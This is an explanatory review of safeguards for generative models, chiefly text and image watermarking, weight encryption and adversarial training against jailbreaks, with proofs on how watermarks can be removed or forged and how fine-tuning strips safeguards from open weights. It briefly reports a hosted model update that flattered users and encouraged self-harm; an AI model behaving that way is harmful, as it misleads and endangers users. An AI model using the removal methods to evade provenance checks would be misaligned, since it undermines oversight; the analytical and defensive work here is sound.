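# Encryption, authentication and adversarial training as safeguards built into generative models

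## What it means to build a safeguard into a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning from many examples. People can misuse one by faking a photograph, imitating someone's voice, running a copy they have no right to, or asking for material that helps them hurt others. Developers have tried three broad kinds of safeguard, built into the model or the software that runs it. Authentication marks or signs the output so other people can check where it came from. Encryption scrambles the model or ties it to a key so only permitted people can run it. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it is learning so similar attacks fail later. How well any of these works depends a good deal on where the developer puts it and whether anyone else has a copy of the model.

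### How a model produces text and images

Most generative models are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The finished model is a very large file of weights and a comparatively small amount of code that does the arithmetic. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it.

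A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 40 per cent, "floor" 15 per cent, and "parliament" almost nothing. In a step called sampling, separate software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that means "end" or the text reaches a maximum length. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, write the probabilities as *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), the chance of each possible token at position *t* given all the tokens before it. The model's weights determine *p* but not which token the software picks.

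Image generators mostly work differently. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces a succession of methods, from networks trained in competing pairs, through models that build a picture token by token, to diffusion and its recent reformulation, flow matching. A diffusion or flow-matching model starts from a picture of pure random noise. The network takes in the noisy picture and the user's prompt and computes a direction in which to change every pixel, the software takes a small step that way, and the picture comes out slightly less noisy than before. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the step as

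*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) · *v*(*x*ᵢ; *t*ᵢ, *c*)

where *x*ᵢ is the picture after *i* steps, *t* is a time that runs from 1 (all noise) down to 0 (no noise), *c* is the prompt in numerical form, and *v* is the network's output. Many current systems carry out these steps on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which saves computing.

In this form of the process, the only randomness is in the starting noise, so the same noise, prompt and weights give the same picture. Text generation uses randomness at every token. In both cases, ordinary software outside the network generates the random numbers, so a developer can hide a signal in them without changing the weights.

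### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard can sit in the weights, in the sampling software, in the provider's service or in the finished file. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights. So does embedding a watermark in them, which makes the model produce marked output in ordinary use. A sampling watermark is added by the software that draws the tokens. The service is everything the provider builds around the model, including user accounts, usage limits, logs, and filters that block certain prompts or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a service built around the model GPT-5. The finished file can carry a signed record of its origin, as under the Content Credentials standard.

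Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, sorts text watermarks along similar lines. A developer can add the signal by training the model, editing its weights afterwards, shifting the token probabilities or changing how tokens are sampled. Other methods alter the training data or the completed text. Training and editing leave the signal in the weights, but changing the probabilities or the sampling takes extra code that runs after the network has computed its output. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave that code out.

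Only the provider runs a hosted model, and it keeps the weights, the sampling software and the service. The user sends a request and controls only the file that comes back, which they can crop, paraphrase or save in another format. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input. A user who can compute that distribution can draw tokens from it however they like, and so controls all four places.

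According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model's host can monitor use, limit request rates, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

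A safeguard meant to travel with an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights, which is the premise of *OpenMarkX* (2025), a platform for testing watermarks on open models. Such a safeguard is harder to remove than a filter, because deleting a filter takes almost no skill, while changing the weights effectively takes data, computing power and some expertise. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning (further training on new data) can undo the safeguards of any model, so they see making removal burdensome as the realistic aim of tamper resistance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes much the same view of marks that identify copies of a model. People can defeat these marks with some effort, but the marks still make anonymous misuse harder.

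The line between hosted and open models is also less sharp than it sounds. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access, and some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model whose weights they never see. Hosted models can also become open through leaks. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with hosted access only, but the weights leaked 12 days later, and anyone who had them could then run the model without the safeguards that relied on the host.

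### What each family addresses and what it leaves alone

| Family | Question it answers | Misuse it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Where did this output come from? | Deception and impersonation | The making of harmful material; output from models that carry no mark |
| Encryption | Who can use the model? | Theft and unlicensed use | Anything a permitted user does with it |
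| Adversarial training | What will the model produce? | Harmful content on request | Copying of the model; deceptive use of innocent-looking output |

Each of these safeguards fails to prevent some kinds of misuse. Even a model well trained to refuse harmful prompts may still generate a picture of a politician shaking hands with a stranger, because the request is harmless until someone adds a false caption. A record of the picture's origin helps in that case. Refusal training is more useful against requests for dangerous instructions, which remain just as usable with a watermark. Requiring a key prevents neither kind of misuse by a customer who has a valid one.

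Encryption is also poorly suited to open release, which is meant to let anybody use the model. It better suits a model that a company wants to keep to itself or sell in a locked form. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive to thieves, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

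### Keys, hashes, signatures and error rates

Authentication and encryption both borrow from cryptography. A secret key is a long random number that its owner keeps private. In a sound design, the protection depends only on the key, so everyone may know the method.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure, called a hash function, computes from any piece of data. Changing one comma in a book produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A keyed pseudorandom function computes a number from a key and an input. The same key and input always give the same number, but without the key, no feasible amount of computing can distinguish the function's numbers from random ones.

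Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, watermarks text as a language model generates it. At each step, the software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key. The result seeds functions that give every candidate token a pseudorandom score, and the sampling procedure favours candidates with high scores. The text reads as ordinary prose, but someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether their average is higher than expected by chance, without access to the model. Short texts give little evidence, as do texts in which the model had hardly any choice of words.

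A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In practice the software signs a hash of the file, so changing a single bit makes the check fail. A watermark, by contrast, is statistical and can survive some editing. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact file, but not that the picture in it is true. If someone strips the signature off, the file looks like any other unsigned file.

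A watermark detector relies on statistical evidence, so it makes two kinds of mistake: it flags some unmarked items and misses some marked ones. Its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of marked items that it finds. The operator sets a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers both rates, so a true positive rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. *OpenMarkX* reports, for one watermark after 300 steps of fine-tuning, a true positive rate of 0.70 at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If a school ran such a detector on 1,000 essays, of which the marked model wrote 100, it would catch 70 of those and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so about two in five flagged essays would be false positives. Souverain points out that choosing the threshold is partly a moral decision, because it determines who bears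 the errors.

Attackers also cause these errors deliberately. They remove marks so that marked content passes as unmarked, or forge marks on other content, for instance to blame a company for an offensive text that its model never produced.

### Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks

Adversarial training, which doesn't use keys, grew out of work on image classifiers, which a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can fool. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a classifier of handwritten digits half on ordinary images and half on images altered to mislead it, and kept producing new alterations aimed at the current version of the model. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of similar size barely helped (error rates stayed between 86 and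 91 per cent), so the benefit came from using alterations designed to mislead the model. The adversarially trained model was still highly confident in its wrong answers.

Adversarial training is a nested optimisation problem in which developers look for the weights that minimise the model's error on the inputs that maximise it. For a language model, the hostile input is usually a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to make the model break its rules, and the desired response is a refusal. The method's weakness is that developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers keep finding new failures.

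Generative adversarial networks, the competing pairs in Shirvani's history, are different from adversarial training, although Ian Goodfellow led the work on both and the two papers appeared in the same year. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), one network produces fake samples while a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. The purpose is to make realistic output, not to make the model safer. Both methods set a minimiser against a maximiser, but *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) notes that the maximiser in adversarial training searches over inputs, while in a generative adversarial network it searches over the discriminator's weights.

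### From proposals to products

By February 2023, two of the three families were already listed among the standard precautions. Solaiman, then at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, surveyed how developers had released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 and listed the technical controls available to them. The list included watermarking and the encryption of weights, along with filters and rate limits, but had no separate entry for adversarial training. No one had yet publicly deployed watermarking at scale for a large generative system. The work on encryption consisted of research designs such as NN-Lock, which lets only the holder of a key use a model and is meant mainly to protect the owner's property.

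The three safeguards have since fared very differently. By October 2024 Google was using SynthID-Text to watermark the output of its Gemini assistant. According to Bengio and colleagues, almost all of the most advanced models now undergo adversarial training. Their 2026 table of technical safeguards includes adversarial training and watermarks but not encrypted weights. They discuss protecting weights separately, as part of company security.

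### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For one setting of SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues prove that, averaged over the random seeds, each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. But a proof's assumptions may not describe a real attacker or a real product. Proofs that a model will behave safely are even more limited. Bengio and colleagues report that these proofs assume use will resemble testing, and that nobody can yet scale them to large models. The evidence for adversarial training therefore comes from experiments.

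A working design shows that engineers can build a safeguard and how much it reduces speed or quality. It is poor evidence of security, because the people who build a safeguard are seldom the ones who try hardest to break it. Controlled experiments test the safeguard against attackers. One successful attack shows that it can fail against someone with that much access and effort, but failed attacks, however many, do not show that it would withstand other attackers.

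Observing systems in public use covers real users at a scale no laboratory can match, but the results are easy to overinterpret. The live test of SynthID-Text collected feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. It is strong evidence that the watermark did not make the answers worse, but it gives no evidence of how many people could remove the watermark, since text that has lost it looks like text that never had one. With open-weight models, even basic counts are hard to get because the copies run on machines the developer cannot see.

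## What mathematical proofs guarantee about watermarks in generated text

The simplest text watermarks need only a secret key and a small change to the sampling step, and elementary probability gives their detectors' false alarm rate. Stronger guarantees, such as a proof that nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked, depend on cryptographic assumptions and require text in which many different next words were plausible.

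### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, split the vocabulary in two before every token. The software hashes the previous token together with a secret key and uses the result to label a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, "green" and the rest "red". A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential, so the software can favour green tokens by adding a constant δ to their scores. If the green tokens together had probability *P*, a green token's own probability *p* becomes

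*p*′ = *p* · e^δ / (1 + *P*(e^δ − 1))

With δ = 2, the combined probability of the green tokens rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if a single red token has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the green share rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. The model therefore still answers correctly when asked for the capital of France, but that token carries almost no watermark signal.

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It works out the colour of each of the *T* tokens and counts the green ones, *G*. In text written without the key, each token has a chance γ of being green, so *G* should be about γ*T*, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that average:

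*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. If 130 are green, *z* = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.24. Under the normal approximation, unmarked text scores that high about 11 times in a million. If only 55 per cent of the tokens were green instead of 65 per cent, it would take 1,800 tokens to reach the same score.

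The false alarm rate doesn't depend on how people write, because the randomness comes from the key and not from the author. Calculating the rate does rely on the tokens' colours being independent. A repeated phrase gets the same colours every time, so a detector should count it only once. A bigger drawback is that the bias changes what the model writes, so someone who collected enough output could notice that certain words follow others too often.

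### A rule that keeps the model's probabilities

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, described a rule without this bias in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). A keyed pseudorandom function uses the last few tokens to assign each candidate token *i* a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for that token.

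Suppose the model assigns one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the function gives them *r* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4. The first word scores 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315 and the second 0.4^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.101, so the software picks the first. The second word would have needed an *r* above 0.63 to win. Averaged over every value the first word's *r* could take, the first word wins exactly 60 per cent of the time.

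The same holds for any number of tokens. Since *r*ᵢ is uniform, the chance that *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) falls below some value *x* is *x*^*p*ᵢ. The chance that all the other tokens score below *x* is the product of their terms, which is *x*^(1−*p*ᵢ) because the probabilities add up to 1. Token *i* therefore wins with probability

∫₀¹ *p*ᵢ *x*^(*p*ᵢ−1) · *x*^(1−*p*ᵢ) d*x* = ∫₀¹ *p*ᵢ d*x* = *p*ᵢ

The detector looks for tokens with an unusually high *r*. The average *r* is 0.5 in unmarked text, but in marked text it is 1/(1+*p*) for a chosen token of probability *p*, which gives 0.625 for the first word in the example and 0.714 for the second. If the model is certain of a token, *p* = 1 and the average is again 0.5, so a passage in which every token is certain carries no mark.

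The guarantee covers each token separately, averaged over the random numbers. Dathathri and colleagues proved the same kind of guarantee for one setting of SynthID-Text. It does not cover several outputs taken together. The same few preceding tokens always produce the same *r* values, so if the software relies on the key alone for randomness, a user who sends one prompt a hundred times gets a hundred identical answers, whereas an ordinary model would vary its answers.

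### Undetectability, and why it needs free choice

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard. A tester may send a model any prompts, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and must then guess whether the model adds a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester without the key does noticeably better than chance. For every test *D* that runs in a feasible (polynomial) time,

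|Pr[*D* outputs 1 given the marked model] − Pr[*D* outputs 1 given the unmarked model]| ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is a security setting, roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, point out that this is stronger than preserving any particular measure of quality. If the watermark made answers worse in some way that a feasible test could pick up, that test would also tell the two models apart.

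When a model has little freedom in its answers, no watermarking scheme can escape testers' notice, avoid flagging human writing and still reliably detect the model's text. Suppose a model gives one particular answer half the time. The watermarked version must also give it half the time, or testers would notice. But a person might write the same answer unaided, so the detector must almost never flag that answer and will miss about half of the watermarked model's replies.

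Cryptographers measure this freedom as entropy. A reply has *b* bits of min-entropy if no version of it has a probability above 2^(−*b*). If the most likely version has exactly that probability, then by the argument just given, the detector must miss at least about 2^(−*b*) of marked replies, minus its false positive rate. To miss fewer than one in a million, it needs replies with at least 20 bits. A one-word answer may have less than one bit, while a page of fiction has far more than 20. Practical schemes need much more than this minimum.

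Christ, Gunn and Zamir met their own standard by letting the model write normally until its choices had accumulated enough entropy, then using that opening stretch and the key to generate the random numbers for the rest of the text. Two replies almost never share such an opening, so the repetition that would reveal the watermark disappears. The proof assumes only a secure pseudorandom function. However, the detector needs the exact opening to recompute the numbers, so in the basic version a small edit there can erase the mark.

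### Codes that let a mark survive edits

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to data sent over noisy lines so that the receiver can recover a message even if some symbols arrive wrong. A crude example is to repeat every bit three times and take the majority. Redundancy creates a visible pattern, which is a problem for a watermark. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) built codes whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the key but decodes reliably for anyone with it.

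The key is a secret list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in a long string of bits, and in a codeword the bits at those positions add up to an even number. In an unrelated string, each check holds half the time. If a fraction η of a codeword's bits have flipped at random, a check on *t* positions still holds with probability (1 + (1−2η)^*t*)/2. With checks on three positions and a fifth of the bits wrong, this probability is 60.8 per cent, so the detector would find about 608 of 1,000 checks satisfied, against about 500 for unrelated text, a clear difference. Real designs use more positions in each check, because shorter checks are easier for an attacker to find.

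To mark a text, the software treats each token as a short series of bits and uses the codeword to bias each bit. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 60 per cent chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 there, the software always outputs 1, and if the codeword has a 0, it outputs 1 only 20 per cent of the time. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the average is still 60 per cent, and the text matches the codeword nine times in ten. If the model had given 1 a 99 per cent chance, the text would match only 51 per cent of the time. The code treats mismatches from such predictable bits as errors, just as it treats a user's edits, so the watermark can survive more editing when the text is less predictable.

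Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark is undetectable and survives cropping together with a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions. The proof's main assumption is that a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. In LPN, an attacker tries to find a secret string of bits. The attacker sees many random strings and learns whether each one's overlap with the secret is even or odd, but a fixed share of these answers are wrong. The attacker could find the secret with school algebra if every answer were correct, but with the errors, every known method takes an enormous amount of computing once the secret is long enough.

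### Letting anyone check

All the schemes described so far use one secret key, and whoever can detect the mark can also add it. A provider can keep the key and offer a checking service, but Fairoze, Garg and colleagues give two reasons this may not be enough in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wonders whether a model wrote their medical summary may not want to send it to the provider. And a court could hardly ask a company accused of generating an offensive text to report whether the text contained its own mark.

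One watermarking scheme hides a digital signature in the text. The model first writes a short block as usual. The software hashes the block, signs the hash with a private key, adds error correction and scrambles the result so that it looks random. It then hides the resulting bits in the blocks that follow by generating candidates for each block until it finds one whose hash matches the next bit. At one bit per block, this takes two tries on average. Anyone can later hash the blocks, reassemble the signature and check it against the public key.

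The proofs assume that nobody can forge the underlying signature, that the hash functions behave like random functions, and that each block contains at least α bits of entropy. If α is 20, then for nearly all hash functions, the candidates that hash to 1 have a combined probability within about 0.2 percentage points of one half, so choosing among candidates by their hash barely disturbs the text. Some blocks contain less entropy than that. For example, the next word after "Tyrannosaurus" is almost certainly "Rex", so retrying is unlikely to change the hash. The software then accepts the wrong bit, and error correction is used to repair it.

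The scheme only works on long text. In the group's experiments, a signature took 328 or 360 bits, which required about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters and about 2,000 with blocks of 32. The software also had to stop the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete, so the scheme is no use for a short email. The signature didn't seem to harm quality. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the output for 250 prompts, no method had a clear lead, and unmarked text scored in the same wide range.

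The theorem guarantees detection only when an unbroken stretch twice as long as a signed passage survives, which is about 2,000 tokens in the most compact setting. It does not cover light edits spread throughout the text. The theorem also guarantees that a flagged text shares a stretch one block long with some genuine output, but the rest could in principle have been written by someone else. In the implementation, a block was 16 or 32 characters, about the length of a short phrase.

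### Tying a flagged text to a real output

A company accused over a forged text and a writer who has learned from a chatbot's answers both need a stronger guarantee than most existing proofs give. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains that those proofs usually limit false positives only for people who have had no contact with the key or anything made with it. Fewer writers will fit that description as marked text spreads, and forgers won't fit it because they can collect marked outputs and study them.

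Lin and colleagues require the detector to accept a text *if and only if* it is close to something the marked model really produced:

the detector accepts ζ ⟺ the attacker has seen an output *y* with Φ(ζ, *y*) = 1

Here Φ is a rule for what counts as close. The "if" direction means mild editing can't remove the mark, and the "only if" direction means nobody can put it on an unrelated text. The equivalence must hold, except with negligible probability, against every efficient attacker who has the public checking key and can request marked outputs.

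An ordinary digital signature fails if even one letter of the text changes, so it cannot serve as a watermark that survives editing. Lin and colleagues combine it with a property-preserving hash, a digest that is much shorter than the text but still reveals whether two texts are close. Signing these digests produces what they call a robust signature, which accepts messages near a signed one and rejects messages far from all signed ones. They show that this method can make any standard signature scheme robust. They then hide the robust signature in the text as a watermark that is undetectable to anyone without the keys.

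So far the construction handles only substitutions. The theorem doesn't cover added or deleted words, which shift everything after them. The hidden message must also fit into the text, so this scheme, too, is for long outputs. The paper is theoretical and gives no running times.

An edited text can count as "close" to the original without being faithful to it. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer alters only one word, yet nobody should blame the model for the new version. Lin and colleagues therefore add a procedure that recovers the original wording from the edited text. A teacher could then compare what a student handed in with what the model wrote, and a company could show what somebody had changed.

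### Limiting what a detector can check

Public checking lets an author keep editing a marked text until the detector no longer flags it. Secret keys prevent this, but a provider may want to allow a university or conference to run checks without letting it scan everything anyone has generated. Huang and colleagues describe a compliance department running a general detector on employees' private drafts, and a stranger scanning someone's posts to learn which subjects they ask a model about.

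One watermarking scheme uses a classifier to give every output a label, such as its subject area. The provider issues detection keys that work only for certain labels, so a conference's robotics chair could check only robotics papers. The scheme uses a constrained pseudorandom function, whose restricted keys compute the function correctly on permitted inputs, while its values on all other inputs look random to the key holder. Those values determine the pseudorandom code that marks each output, so a marked biology paper looks unmarked to the robotics chair. The chair can still misuse the key within robotics.

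The proof relies on LPN for the codes and, for the constrained functions, on either the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns discrete logarithms, or learning with errors (LWE), which resembles LPN with larger numbers. It also assumes that the classifier almost never gives different labels to two answers to the same prompt, or to a text before and after a small edit. The failure rate must shrink towards zero faster than any inverse power of the text length. Real classifiers are not that good, and a wrong label would leave the rightful checker with a key that doesn't work. The scheme also takes extra computation to classify every output and evaluate the constrained function.

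### A proof that travels with a picture

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) takes a different approach to public checking, and applies to images rather than text. Its software derives a watermark from a secret key, the prompt, the random seed and the model's name, and builds it into the starting noise of a diffusion model. It then issues a separate file with a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded starting noise follows the watermarking rule. Readers can check this proof without learning the secrets behind it. Full acceptance requires both a high detection score and a valid proof tied to the image's exact pixels.

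To save computation, the proof examines only 32 of 1,000 recorded positions, so a forger who breaks the rule in a few of them might go undetected. With *q* bad positions, the chance of missing all of them is at most (1 − *q*/1000)^32. For 125 bad positions, the exact chance is 1.3 per cent, and for 500 it is below one in four billion. Ko and Kim's bound on forgery adds to this the chance of breaking the hash function SHA-256 or the proof system. The bound applies to an attacker who doesn't have the key and chooses one picture before learning which positions the proof will examine. It doesn't cover someone who tries many pictures until the proof misses all the bad positions in one of them.

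The proof is projected to take 17 seconds to make and takes up 2.81 megabytes, often more than the picture itself. Saving the picture in another format changes the pixels and invalidates the proof. Checking the score alone tolerates such changes but is much easier to fool. When Ko and Kim gave an attacker full access to the detector, 76 per cent of forgeries passed the score check and none passed the full check. They concede that an ordinary signature from a trusted party is a simpler and sufficient way to show that a picture is unaltered. The proof adds evidence that the producer embedded the watermark.

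### The hardness assumptions since October 2026

Mathematicians cannot yet prove that breaking these schemes takes an infeasible amount of computing. The security theorems show only that anyone who could break the watermark could also solve some problem that researchers have long been unable to solve efficiently. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found new algorithms for several famous problems of this kind, which raises the question of whether any watermark's security proof relies on an assumption that no longer holds.

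OpenAI refuted the best known of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but not to hard problems in general. For instance, it doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The post describes no faster attack on LPN, lattices or signatures. The algorithm is also far from practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that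 fits in any computer's memory.

The hypothesis is not a stated assumption of any watermark described here. Huang and colleagues describe pseudorandom codes as assuming "sub-exponential hardness" of LPN, which is a weaker assumption than exponential hardness. Liu and Yu recount that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a sub-exponential algorithm for LPN in 2003, with a running time of roughly 2^(*n*/log *n*) for a secret of *n* bits. Christ and Gunn assume only that no attack runs in about 2^√*n*. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants, the known attack takes around 2^753 steps, while the assumption rules out attacks of around 2^100 steps.

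A result from late November bears more directly on the attribute-based keys, which can rest on LWE. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, an AI at Anthropic discovered a quantum algorithm that makes RingLWE and ModuleLWE, two variants with extra algebraic structure, no longer hard for quantum computers in theory. The algorithm's constants appear to make it impractical even on a large quantum computer. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, relays that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind that plain LWE uses. A developer who used a structured variant for speed would have more reason to worry.

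In a joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December 2026, OpenAI reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. The newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Fairoze and colleagues used BLS signatures, which rely on elliptic curves, and no public information shows whether the weaknesses affect these signatures. Their design would work with another signature scheme, but a longer signature would need a longer text.

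### Conditions that the theorems take for granted

Proofs that a watermark survives editing must specify which edits they cover, usually by limiting the share of symbols changed or requiring that a stretch of text stay intact. People also paraphrase, translate, shorten, and combine paragraphs from two chatbots in one essay, and these edits may not meet either condition. Christ and Gunn's guarantee covers random errors, but someone trying to remove a watermark chooses which changes to make. Fairoze and colleagues aimed to protect only intact stretches, partly because other researchers had proved that no watermark can, in general, survive every rewording that keeps the meaning.

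Programs can also differ from the mathematics in small ways that matter. Fairoze and colleagues wrote their proofs about tokens but embedded the signature in characters in their implementation, because splitting the same text into tokens twice doesn't always give the same tokens. A detector working from different tokens would have computed different hashes and missed the signature.

None of the proofs holds once the wrong person has the secret key. A thief with the key to a green-list watermark can mark any text and test whether their edits have removed a mark. If the provider publishes a checking key, detectors don't need to store a secret, but someone still holds the private signing key. If that key leaks, the provider can replace it for future outputs but can no longer use the old signatures to show which earlier texts are genuine.

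All the text schemes also assume that the provider runs the sampling software, so none of the theorems covers text that people generate from downloaded weights with their own software.

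## What mathematical proofs rule out

### Anyone with the weights can do their own sampling

No sampling watermark can be enforced on a person who has the model's weights, and a short argument shows this without cryptography. Drawing tokens is a separate step from computing their probabilities, so that person can draw them with their own random numbers. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as the unmarked model's output, and therefore the same quality. It does not depend on the secret key, so a detector flags it only at the false positive rate.

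This defeats all the text watermarks described so far, from green lists to hidden signatures, because they act on the probabilities or the random choices after the network has run. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call this way of watermarking the standard approach for language models. Marks in an image's starting noise fail for the same reason, since the user can supply different noise. Even a hosted service would be vulnerable if it returned the full list of probabilities at every step.

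The argument doesn't apply to safeguards that change the probabilities themselves. Ordinary sampling reproduces a watermark trained into the weights, and a model trained to refuse still gives refusals a high probability. The argument also doesn't apply to encryption if the user needs the key to compute the probabilities. Sampling at home produces a file without the provider's signature, but it doesn't help anyone forge that signature. All of these safeguards can fail in other ways, particularly if the user alters the weights.

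### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

Users of a hosted model can work only on the finished text. Zhang and colleagues asked whether any watermark could withstand everything such a user might do to that text. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output significantly worse. A *weak* watermark withstands only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. The robustness proofs in the previous section all concern weak watermarks.

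The definition relies on a quality score *Q*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. An attacker who starts with a marked answer *y* succeeds by producing some *y*′ for which

Detect(*x*, *y*′) = 0 and *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*)

Here, *y*′ doesn't have to mean the same as *y*. For example, a student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a faithful paraphrase.

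Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

A detector that rarely flags unmarked writing must leave most good answers unflagged, so marked answers are a small part of all the good ones. Enough random changes remove any connection to the starting text, just as enough shuffling removes the original order of a pack of cards. Because the secret key influenced only the starting text, the final text is almost independent of the key, and the detector flags it about as often as it flags unmarked writing.

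In the basic form of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the probability is about 45 per cent. It is halved because the assumptions cover only answers of at least median quality. If they hold for nearly all answers, the probability approaches 1 − ε, or 90 per cent in the example. The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the "mixing time" divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. The mixing time is the number of steps until the text is effectively independent of the starting text.

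The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which scheme the provider uses, and can use weaker models than the one that wrote the text. The theorem still holds even if the watermark uses the model's internal workings and the detector reads the prompt, so training a watermark into the weights doesn't avoid it. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves another impossibility result under similarly generous conditions.

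### How well the assumptions fit real attackers

Zhang and colleagues admit that their second assumption fails for some prompts. If a question has only one acceptable answer, any change to the answer lowers its quality. But then the provider can't embed a watermark either, because the output has too little entropy, as explained earlier. They base their first assumption on the belief, which they don't prove, that checking an answer is usually easier than writing one. They also expect attackers to benefit more than defenders as models improve.

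The most thorough reply is an experiment by Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025). *Sandcastles in the Storm* edited watermarked texts up to 1,000 times and then asked a language model which of two starting texts each had come from. The model was right in 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. Because the edited texts could still be traced to their starting texts, the mixing time, which the theorem does not quantify, must be much longer than these attacks.

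However, a text can lose its watermark while keeping its plot. Complete mixing is enough to remove a watermark, but the theorem does not show that it is necessary. The edits in this experiment removed the watermark 26 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent after human reviewers excluded the texts that had got worse.

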